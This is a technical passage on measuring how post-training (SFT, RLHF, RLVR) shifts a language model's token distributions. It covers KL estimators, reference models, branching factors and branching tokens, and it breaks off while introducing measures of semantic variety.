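The Rao–Blackwellized estimator averages over every possible next token instead of sampling one, but it still samples the prefixes. If the models disagree strongly only after an opening that the trained model writes once in 10,000 stories, a sample of a few hundred stories will probably miss the disagreement.

#### A correct value can give the wrong penalty

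Training also needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which determines how the penalty changes the model. An estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding k1 directly to the training loss has no effect on average, because its expected gradient is zero. It still adds noise, and the paper's runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at three of the four penalty strengths tested. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a run in which the k1 estimate fell below zero, which a true KL divergence cannot do, while the model drifted freely.

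Shah and colleagues get the correct gradient by subtracting k1 from the reward instead. GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which in effect penalizes a forward KL at each token. Conversely, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k2 gives the wrong value for the reverse KL but the correct gradient. The training library verl has an option that reports k3's value and uses k2's gradient. A paper that gives only the penalty coefficient β therefore doesn't establish which divergence, if any, the training penalized.

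Shah and colleagues also measured the forward KL and the entropy at several points while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The forward KL stayed lower and the entropy stayed higher with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, but the model trained with k1 scored better on the tests.

### The reference model and the prefixes

A KL divergence from the SFT model leaves out any plots lost during SFT, as in the earlier example. The Hugging Face PPO trainer makes this easy to overlook because, if the user names no reference model, it uses a copy of the model from the start of the run.

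A model described as the "base model" may already have been trained to follow instructions. Shah and colleagues write that they used the initial base model as the reference in all their experiments, but one of those models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The KL divergence from that model covers only the later training on mathematics.

Some methods also move the reference during training. The Hugging Face GRPO trainer has an option, off by default, that shifts the reference toward the current model every 512 steps. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average as its reference. Suppose a program replaced the reference with the current model each time the number of plots halved. Six halvings would take the model from 64 plots to one, and the logged divergence would never exceed 0.69 nats, although the final model would be 4.16 nats from the original.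 PPO programs also log the divergence between consecutive versions of the model, which can stay very small throughout a collapse. The PPO documentation warns users not to confuse this figure with the divergence from the reference.

The reported KL depends as much on which text supplies the prefixes as on the reference. Suppose again that the trained model opens its stories at sea 99.9 percent of the time, while the reference model opens half of its stories in a forest. After "sea", the two models give the same probabilities for later tokens. After "forest", the trained model moves the story back to the coast, which adds 5 nats of KL over the later tokens. Those tokens add 0.001 × 5, or 0.005 nats, to the average total if the trained model writes the prefixes, and 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 nats, if the reference model writes them.

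The chain rule gives a sequence-level KL only when the prefixes come from the model that the divergence averages over, which is the trained model for reverse KL and the reference model for forward KL. Other combinations can still be informative, but they are not sequence-level KLs. GRPO's k3 penalty, for example, combines a forward KL at each token with prefixes from the trained model.

People often compare two finished models by running both over a fixed collection of text. The exact sum over the vocabulary still gives a valid KL divergence after each prefix. But according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of KL divergence unless the tokens come from the model being measured. Training runs can also violate this condition slightly, because many generate responses with faster software whose probabilities differ a little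 from those of the training software.

The prefix also includes the prompt. An RLVR run on mathematics normally measures divergence on mathematics prompts, so its log doesn't measure any change in the model's stories.

### What training libraries log

Many current RLVR runs record no KL divergence from a reference model. In the Hugging Face GRPO trainer, the KL penalty coefficient β is zero by default, so the trainer doesn't load a reference model, which saves memory and time. It logs the divergence only if the user sets a nonzero β. The documentation cites several studies that found the penalty not essential for GRPO. The swift library follows the same logging rule. The October 2026 version of verl's *Config Explanation* lists two ways to apply a KL penalty, both off by default, and verl enables the reference model only if one of them is on.

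When RLVR recipes include a KL penalty, it can be very small. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001 in a sample configuration for reproducing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. TRL's PPO trainer, intended for RLHF, still defaults to 0.05 and estimates the divergence with k1.

Lambert describes a move away from the KL penalty in models that use tools. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

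A developer who drops the KL penalty can still measure the divergence. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model that logged it with β at zero. The KL divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. If the developer saves the original model, anyone with access to it and the trained model can also compute the divergence after training, choosing the direction of the KL, the prompts and the prefixes.

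Even when it omits KL, the Hugging Face GRPO log includes the average entropy per token and the share of prompts for which every response earned the same reward. The documentation treats a high share as a sign of little diversity, but eight correct solutions all earn the same reward whether they use eight different methods or are copies of one another.

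## Divergence at the opening of a response

Every later token in a response depends on the first. Suppose the reference model has ten equally likely first tokens for a story, and each leads to different plots. The trained model picks one of them 99.5 percent of the time and divides the remaining 0.5 percent evenly among the other nine. Given the same first token, the two models assign identical probabilities to every continuation. The KL divergence is 2.26 nats at the first token and zero everywhere else, which averages 0.0045 nats per token over 500 tokens.

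The two models differ only at the first of 500 positions, but they produce very different sets of stories. A story's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so changing the first one scales the probability of the whole story. Every story with the favored opening becomes about ten times more likely, and every other story becomes 180 times less likely. In a sample of 100 stories, the reference model will use each opening about ten times. The trained model has a 61 percent chance of using the same opening for all 100.

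### Which tokens alignment changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to locate the changes. It compared three pairs of base and aligned models, all with about 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 instructions, the aligned model wrote a response by taking its most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). The researchers then gave the base model the same prefix at each position and recorded how it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

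For Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent marginal and 7.8 percent shifted. The last figure is slightly above the 5 to 7 percent that the paper reports for the three pairs. Most of the shifted tokens were what Lin and colleagues call stylistic, such as greetings, connectives like "However", and words that begin a refusal or a warning. Facts were mostly at unshifted positions, including the breed's name and details of its weight and length in a response about the Chihuahua.

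The average KL divergence also fell as the response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average among the base model's predictions. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mainly teaches a base model which style and format to use.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same ranking method to models trained on reasoning problems and found that GRPO changed the base model's token distribution much less than SFT did.

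But the top-ranked token can stay the same while much of the variety is lost. Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 30 percent, and the aligned model gives the same token 99 percent. The position counts as unshifted, but the KL divergence there is about 1.14 nats, and the combined probability of all other tokens has fallen from 70 percent to 1 percent. The 77.7 percent of positions counted as unshifted may therefore include some where the probabilities changed substantially. Greedy decoding also gives only one response per instruction, so this method can't measure how much responses to the same instruction vary.

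### Whether a stylistic token can narrow content

Some stylistic tokens also affect a response's content. Lin and colleagues note that "Here", as in "Here are some", often leads to a list of items. A response that starts this way is unlikely to become an anecdote or an argument for a single answer, even though "Here" gives no information about the subject.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) provides a more direct test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems where responses usually begin with a word like "To", "First" or "Let". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 65 percent, and its twentieth most likely about 0.001 percent. The researchers chose the first token and let the model write the rest normally. It solved 87.7 percent of the problems when it started with the most likely token and 85.4 percent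 when it started with the twentieth, so openings that it almost never used worked nearly as well.

They then checked whether the first token changed the rest of the response. They sampled responses in four ways: normally, always with the top-ranked first token, always with the twentieth, and with a first token drawn evenly from the top twenty. They deleted the first token from every response, embedded the remaining text, and averaged the distances between responses to the same problem. Drawing evenly from the top twenty gave the most varied continuations. Always using the twentieth token also gave more variety than normal sampling, but not in a similar comparison during training. Mixing several first tokens increased variety in both cases.

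Distances between embeddings don't show how many solution methods the responses contain, and mathematics problems allow less invention than stories do. The experiment does show that a word with almost no content of its own can affect the content of the text after it.

Kim and No also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma4-31B. On GSM8K, the tuned version put 99.5 percent of its probability on one first token, while the base model spread its probability much more widely. Forcing the twentieth-ranked token instead of the first lowered the base model's accuracy from 70.0 to 55.3 percent but barely changed the tuned model's (96.66 against 96.63 percent). The tuned model therefore almost always starts with the same token, even though the twentieth-ranked one works about as well. Because the comparison covers all of Gemma's post-training at once, it can't show which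 stage caused the narrowing.

The first position also seems to matter more than the ones just after it. When Kim and No trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, 98.64 percent of test problems had at least one correct answer among 64 attempts. Spreading the training responses over several first tokens raised this to 99.39 percent. Doing the same at the second token gave 98.48 percent, and doing it at the most uncertain of the first 64 positions gave 97.95 percent. These differences are small and come from a single model that was already close to the maximum score.

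A large divergence at a stylistic token does not always affect content. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for positions where the KL divergence between two models was highest relative to their entropies, and sampled 20 short completions from each model there. Its examples include a choice between single and double dollar signs around a formula, and whether to start a Markdown heading. The method found no differences in behavior more interesting than these. The only way to tell whether a divergent token affects meaning is to compare the texts that follow from each option.

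### The branching factor

The most detailed measurements of how much alignment narrows the opening come from Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They use the branching factor, which for responses of N tokens is

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. The name comes from picturing generation as a path through a tree that forks at every token. The effective number of responses is exp(H), and a regular tree with B branches at every fork has B^N endpoints after N tokens. Setting the two equal gives the formula. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain at each token as it would be about a fair coin toss.

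Yang and colleagues estimated H from 50 samples per prompt, drawn at temperature 1. At each step, they kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90 percent of the probability. For short responses, they averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions. For long ones, they approximated this with the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation. They then averaged over samples, took the exponential, and averaged over prompts.

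The negative log-probability of the next sampled token can substitute for the entropy because, after any given prefix, the two are equal on average. The errors at different positions are uncorrelated, so the variance of their mean over N tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens. A limited number of samples still misses rare branches, which makes the estimates too low. The ratio between a base model and its aligned version is more reliable than either value alone. Values for model families with different tokenizers aren't directly comparable, since one tokenizer may split a word that another keeps whole.

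The main experiments covered base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, writing that had to avoid certain words, news articles, stories based on 11 human-written plots, and continuations of random strings. Further tests added the OLMo-2 and Qwen3 model families, as well as summarization and multilingual prompts.

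Alignment lowered the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, the drop could be about tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor over blocks of five tokens, so these numbers describe short openings, not just the first word. If they held at each of the first five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings (12⁵) and the aligned model about 2.5. Among the Llama models, alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The reduction was smallest for OLMo-2.

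They also compared training stages on the story task. In one openly released set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or the RLHF algorithm PPO then lowered it to 2.17. The stage with the larger effect varies between models. SFT caused a drop of 42.3 percent in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and DPO a drop of 20.5 percent, while in the 13-billion-parameter version the drops were 14.9 percent for SFT and 25.6 percent for DPO.

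The branching factor usually fell as a response went on, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again, in both kinds of model. They treat the curve for one aligned Qwen3 model with caution because its values were too low to measure reliably. They conclude that the decline comes largely from a model conditioning on its own growing text. Alignment lowers the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

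#### Giving a base model an aligned-style prefix

Yang and colleagues suggest that base models already contain the narrow paths that aligned models follow, and that alignment steers generation onto them through stylistic tokens such as "Sure". If so, a base model should become more predictable as soon as it is given a few such tokens.

One test of the idea used a procedure called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever the base model's top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on a collection of general instructions, and more slowly but still considerably on MMLU.

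This supports the view that the two models differ mainly at the opening of a response and then continue it in the same few ways. Lin and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which an untuned Llama-2 could answer a question fluently when its response began with "Thank you for asking! The".

In the nudging test, the smaller model supplies words where the base model is most uncertain, so some of the drop may come from settling difficult choices, regardless of the words' style. Supplying equally unlikely words in a different style at the same positions would help separate the two explanations.

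#### What entropy per token leaves out

A branching factor doesn't show whether different tokens lead to different meanings. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that gives two near-synonyms equal probability and continues in almost the same way after either. Its branching factor at that choice is 2, although its responses all mean the same thing. Another model might give one token a 99 percent probability and the remaining 1 percent to a token that leads to a completely different text. Its branching factor there is only about 1.06, even though its responses can differ in meaning.

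The average also doesn't show where the choices occur. For example, when writing texts of two tokens, one model might choose evenly between two options at each token, while another chooses evenly among four options at the first token and has only one at the second. Both models can write four texts and have a branching factor of 2. But the first token determines the second model's whole text, so changing that token's probabilities could remove three of the four texts.

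Entropy also differs from divergence. If a base model always began with "Once" and its aligned version always began with "Sure", both would have a branching factor of 1 at the first token, yet their KL divergence there would be infinite. The fall from 12 to 1.2 shows that aligned models have far fewer ways to begin, but it doesn't measure how many plots or answers disappeared with the lost openings. Yang and colleagues cite other studies that found less variety of meaning in aligned models, and leave to future work how branching factor and variety of meaning are related for individual prompts.

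### Why divergence gathers at the start

Plots of KL divergence against token position show the same early peak in several kinds of training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on requests aligned models are supposed to refuse, per-token KL between aligned and base models is much higher in the first few tokens than later. *Sparse but Critical* reports that divergence in RLVR has a peak near the start of the response and a smaller rise at the end.

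One explanation is that the model has less to learn at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a base model tends to continue the kind of text it is given. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model already assigns high probability to more refusal, so training it on the rest of the refusal changes little.

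In SFT, if the model gives the next training token a probability p, the loss is −ln p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) is −(1 − p). Its magnitude is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5 percent and 0.01 for a token at 99 percent. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, in both SFT and DPO, the gradients from later token positions are small at the start of training if the base model gives each of those tokens a probability close to 1.

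That condition is stronger than what they measured. They took 256 requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer, and computed the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave each token. The average probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but stayed well below 1. They consider values around 0.5 high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and say the result supports a softer version of their assumption. But at a probability of 0.5, the push on the token's logit is still 0.5, and a long response has many such tokens.

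The conclusion may still hold for a different reason. If the training responses use "cannot" and "can't" equally often at some point, and the base model does too, the pushes from different examples cancel out. Later positions where this happens contribute little on average, even though no single token is close to certain. A position's average contribution depends on how well the base model already matches the training text after each prefix, and the base model may match a refusal's later sentences much better than its opening.

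RLVR could also narrow the opening through GRPO, which applies each response's relative score to every token in it. Kim and No point out that a word like "To" therefore gets as much credit for a correct solution as the steps that solved the problem. They found that the probability of the most likely first token rose steadily during training. Shared credit doesn't fully explain this rise, because a common opening also appears in most failed responses and is penalized for those. If all openings led to correct solutions equally often, the credit and penalties would cancel out on average. Small differences in accuracy, or chance differences between samples, could still add up over many training steps.

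#### Training that reaches further into the response

Divergence doesn't always peak early. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by giving a copy of Qwen3-0.6B extra instructions to respond safely. They compared it with the ordinary model on the ordinary model's responses to 500 requests that it should refuse. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also high at particular words, including "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". But after SFT on safe responses, the model still differed from the teacher along the whole response. Fu and colleagues attribute this to SFT weighting every position equally, which they say spreads the updates over the full text.

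This appears to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' account, in which SFT mainly changes the opening. Fu and colleagues plotted the trained model's distance from the teacher, so their measurements don't resolve the conflict. Measuring its distance from the original model at each position would show more directly where SFT made changes.

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses automatically checked rewards to make reasoning models safer, and explicitly aims to change more than the first few tokens. It measures the average KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model at each token position. The divergence stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts, but remained very low on general prompts.

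## Divergence at branching tokens later in the text

A response can still change direction long after its opening. A branching token is one whose replacement by another plausible token would change the content or outcome of the rest of the text. Suppose a 500-token solution to a geometry problem contains one, at position 200. There the reference model writes "coordinates" with a probability of 60 percent and "angles" with 40 percent, and each word leads to a different method. After training, the model writes "coordinates" 98 percent of the time. The KL divergence at that position is

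0.98 ln(0.98/0.60) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.40) = 0.42 nats.

If the two models agree everywhere else, the KL divergence over the response averages 0.42/500, or about 0.0008 nats per token. The method based on angles used to appear in about 40 of 100 solutions and now appears in about two.

The same shift between "so" and "thus" would also give 0.42 nats, but it would leave both methods as common as before. As with stylistic tokens at the opening, we can tell whether the choice matters only from the text that follows.

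### Where RLVR changes the probabilities

*Sparse but Critical* examines where in a response RLVR changes the model's token distributions. The Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics. Both versions were trained with forms of GRPO, which limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. SimpleRL, the more conservative recipe, uses ordinary GRPO. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) drops the KL penalty and raises the limit on increases, typically from 20 to 28 percent, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It also skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same problem.

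The team measured each position with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares both distributions with their average:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

Swapping the two models doesn't change the result. It always lies between zero and ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), even if one model gives a token zero probability. In the geometry example, it is 0.13 nats.

Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. The team computed both models' next-token probabilities after every prefix of those solutions. Divergence was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO, the figure given earlier, and at more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why its divergence is small at most positions. Smaller Qwen models, Mistral-Small-24B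 and a set of graduate-level science questions gave similar results.

These percentages could depend on a sampling setting, because the team compared the distributions that the models sampled from, which kept only the most likely tokens that together reach 70 percent of the probability. If the base model gives its top token 75 percent and the trained model gives the same token 99 percent, the cutoff leaves both models with only that token, and the JS divergence is zero. Without the cutoff, the KL divergence would be 0.24 nats, and the base model would choose a different token 25 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the trained model. The team repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions.

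Averaged over many solutions, divergence has an early peak and a smaller rise at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In any single solution, however, high values occur throughout. The word at a position predicts its divergence poorly. For example, "the" was among the most common words at high-divergence positions, but the two models' predictions agreed at most of its occurrences.

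Where the models differed, RLVR mostly selected tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80 percent of these cases for DAPO and over 90 percent for SimpleRL. Only about 5 percent of DAPO's top tokens in these cases, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a probability below 1 percent in the base model. As with plots, settling on an option that was already likely adds little to the total KL divergence, even if it removes every method that the other options led to.

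### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out whether the few divergent positions matter, the team let one model write a solution while the other chose some of its tokens. The forward version works as follows:

1. Both models compute their next-token probabilities after the current prefix.
2. If the JS divergence is above a threshold (0.03 nats for SimpleRL on AIME 2024), the program draws the next token from the trained model. Otherwise it draws from the base model.
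3. After a set number of draws from the trained model, the base model finishes the solution alone.
4. The team scores 32 solutions per problem and repeats the procedure with a larger number of draws.

The reverse version swaps the two models' roles. Both models would often have picked the same token, so the table counts only draws that changed the token. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, 38 of the 75 draws did.

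| Test | Model that writes | Model that supplies tokens | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
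| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, swapping 38 tokens from SimpleRL into the base model's output tripled the base model's accuracy, matching SimpleRL's. Swapping 29 base-model tokens into SimpleRL's output undid the gain. DAPO improves the base model more, and matching or undoing its gain took more swaps. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the words they replaced, so a reader can't reliably spot an influential token.

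This experiment measured accuracy, not diversity. It shows that a few tokens have great leverage over the outcome, and that leverage is what would let a model collapse at a handful of positions. It doesn't show that one did. SimpleRL's correct solutions might use fewer methods than the base model's, or more, and accuracy is the same either way. Counting the methods in each set of 32 solutions, with and without swaps, would test this directly. (Other researchers switch between models in a similar way to restore variety.)

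The gain in accuracy also requires very little divergence. If correct and incorrect solutions are the two classes in the earlier split into meaning and wording, raising accuracy from 8 to 25 percent requires a total KL divergence of at least 0.13 nats, or about 0.00013 per token in a 1,000-token solution. DAPO's rise from 8 to 44 percent requires at least 0.47 nats. Both figures are well below the 1.39 nats for losing three of four methods, so accuracy can improve greatly while the model keeps most of its methods.

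The team also proves a limit on how far the mixed model can diverge from the trained one. If the threshold applies to KL divergence, the total divergence is at most the threshold times the number of tokens drawn from the base model. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and about 900 such tokens, the limit is 27 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. The evidence that the mixed model behaves like the trained one comes from its accuracy instead.

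A training experiment gave a less clear result. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO while giving up to 15 percent more weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most. Average accuracy on three tests rose from 42.5 to 45.1 percent. Giving the same tokens up to 15 percent less weight also raised it, to 44.9 percent, so the choice of which tokens to favor made almost no difference.

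### SFT changes many more positions

The team trained another copy of Qwen2.5-32B with SFT for five epochs on 42,000 worked solutions from a DeepSeek-R1 dataset. SFT produced many more high-divergence positions than DAPO, and the divergences there were larger. Average divergence was higher throughout the response, with an additional peak at the start. SFT also more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. At positions where the SFT and base models differed, the SFT model's entropy was substantially lower.

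RLVR therefore keeps a model close to the base model at most positions, but alignment does not always, because it often includes SFT.

Some of those changes probably affect only wording, which the JS measurements don't separate from content. The SFT model learned to imitate another model's solutions, and the base model may assign low probability to their style even where the mathematics is the same. A broad shift in style can leave the variety of methods intact, just as changing "do not" to "don't" in a set of stories leaves their plots unchanged.

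SFT also changed the model's weights more than reinforcement learning did when both methods used the same number of examples and training steps. On a scale where zero means identical weights, the 32-billion-parameter model changed by 0.0035 under SFT and 0.0014 under reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 0.0094 and 0.0014.

### Entropy as a guide to branching tokens

A simple way to look for branching tokens is to pick out the positions with the highest entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than a million tokens of AIME solutions written by Qwen3-8B. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at 20 percent. The paper calls the tokens in that top fifth forking tokens. An entropy of 0.672 nats is an effective number of 1.96, or nearly a coin toss, and the choice between "coordinates"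 and "angles" in the geometry example is just above this threshold. "Wait", "however" and "suppose" were among the words with the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of code or formulas had the lowest.

In one test, lowering the temperature only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at other tokens. Raising it worked far better at forking tokens, since raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense. Training with DAPO on only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as ordinary training for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-32B, it beat ordinary training by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80 percent of tokens did much worse.

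After RLVR, a model seems to be uncertain at mostly the same positions as before. After 1,360 steps of DAPO on Qwen3-14B, about 87 percent of the highest-entropy positions were also among the base model's highest-entropy positions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, among 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics prompts, the half with higher entropy accounted for 99.8 percent of the total shift, and the top tenth for 70.3 percent. One likely reason for this concentration is that RLVR learns only from sampled tokens, and the model rarely samples an alternative where it is nearly certain. The concentration is weaker for some training recipes. In the Qwen Pilot Team's data, SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain positions, but DAPO also overrode many confident predictions.

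#### How many uncertain tokens branch

High entropy at a token doesn't establish that its alternatives lead to text with different meanings. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the tokens that plan a solution. They used embeddings to group short phrases from successful solutions by meaning, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted every token in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others may only vary the phrasing or the details of a calculation.

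The 10 percent figure partly reflects how rare planning phrases are. If they made up 3 percent of all tokens, they could fill at most a tenth of the top 30 percent, even if all of them had high entropy. The method also misses decisive choices that don't use a stock phrase. For example, choosing a variable can commit a solution to a method as firmly as announcing a change of approach. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide where to branch off from a greedy solution to an AIME problem. The most common tokens at these points were symbols such as "x", "(" and "=", and 83 percent of the points came during or right after a key step.

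Near-synonyms, which can inflate the branching factor, also cause errors in this method. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) shows a high-entropy position where the model's only likely choices are "company" and "company's".

Connecting words are harder to classify. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split each next-token distribution into three choices: whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and which content token to write otherwise. If s and t are the probabilities that models p and q give to connectives and formatting, the KL divergence at the position splits the same way:

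KL(p ‖ q) = KL(s ‖ t) + s · KL(connectives) + (1 − s) · KL(content).

The first term compares only the probabilities s and t, and the others compare the models' choices within each group. If the trained model writes a connective 90 percent of the time, the divergence between the models' choices of content words adds only a tenth of its value to the total.

Entropy splits in a similar way, so ranking positions by total entropy can be misleading. In an example constructed by Papamichalis and Ruane, the position with the higher total entropy has only 0.08 nats of uncertainty about content, while the other has 1.34. In real models, the share of high-entropy positions that rank high mainly because of connectives and formatting was 26 to 41 percent for models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, but at most 3 percent for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models.

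Connectives can still affect what comes next. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that knowing the connective reduced uncertainty about the first content token after it by an average of 0.81 nats (the mutual information between the two). For example, a solution that continues with "wait" is more likely to go back and check something than one that continues with "thus".

### Resampling the continuations

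A direct test is to replace a token and see what the model writes next. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question. At every position, they took each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used Google's Gemini Flash to extract the final answer from each continuation, then weighted the answers by the tokens' probabilities to get a distribution of outcomes at every position. Finally, they used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in that distribution along the response.

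One question was about an American actress born on a certain date. Through the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At the next token the model generated "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with that wrong answer. Other changes happened at tokens that look trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model generated an opening parenthesis.

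The analysis covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At least one sudden change appeared in 63 percent of responses on a letter puzzle, 43 percent on MMLU exam questions and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. Analyzing each response took about a million tokens and cost roughly two dollars. *Forking Fast* (2026), a cheaper follow-up, checked the approach with 1,000 continuations per alternative instead of 30. With that many samples, the outcome distribution changed smoothly at almost every position and jumped only at a few, so some of the smaller fluctuations seen with 30 samples are probably noise.

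Pang and colleagues save computation by using entropy to choose candidate positions and resampling to check them. They take the five positions with the highest entropy in a response, try three alternatives at each, and sample ten continuations per alternative. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations reach a different final answer. This check rules out positions where the alternatives are only synonyms, but the method misses branching tokens where the model was confident, because it tests only high-entropy positions.

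The task was to decide whether two numbers in company documents describe the same fact. After SFT followed by RLVR, the tokens that changed Qwen3-8B's answer were often words specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". After RLVR alone, they were more often general words like "but" and "because". Training can therefore change which tokens are branching points, as well as the probabilities at existing ones.

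Another approach is to ask the model for its answer partway through a solution. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) inserts a phrase such as "So the final answer is" at line breaks and records the probabilities of the first answer token. A large JS divergence between one line break and the next suggests that the step between them changed the likely answer. In one AIME solution, the researchers chose ten positions with this answer probe and ten with an entropy method. At six of the ten entropy positions, every test continuation was correct, so the outcome was already settled. The changes in the chance of a correct answer added up to 1.56 across the answer probe's positions and 0.44 across the entropy positions. This comparison covers only one solution, but methods based on the model's changing answer also ranked first in all eight combinations of model and test that the researchers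 tried.

All of these tests count outcomes as different only if their final answers differ. They would miss the branching token in the geometry example, because solving the problem with coordinates or with angles should give the same answer.

Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a story's opening sentence and two possible endings, then classified each story it wrote by the ending it reached. Only 7 percent of the stories had a sudden change in the odds between the endings. However, the researchers estimated that the model had, on average, only a 27 percent chance of finishing a story without sampling an alternative token that sharply shifted those odds. Many unlikely alternatives could each redirect the story, and their small probabilities added up. The classification recorded only the ending, so it would have missed a token that sent the characters to sea instead of into a forest if the story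 still ended the same way.

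## Why measures of meaning and token statistics move separately

Any measure of variety depends on which texts count as the same, and so does whether a token branches. Researchers compare texts in several ways, from counting words to testing whether one text implies another. The results often conflict with each other and with token statistics such as entropy.

### Five ways to measure variety

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about how a sailor's voyage ended:

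- He came home safely.
- The sailor returned unharmed.
- Our mariner got back unhurt.
- That seaman arrived in one piece.

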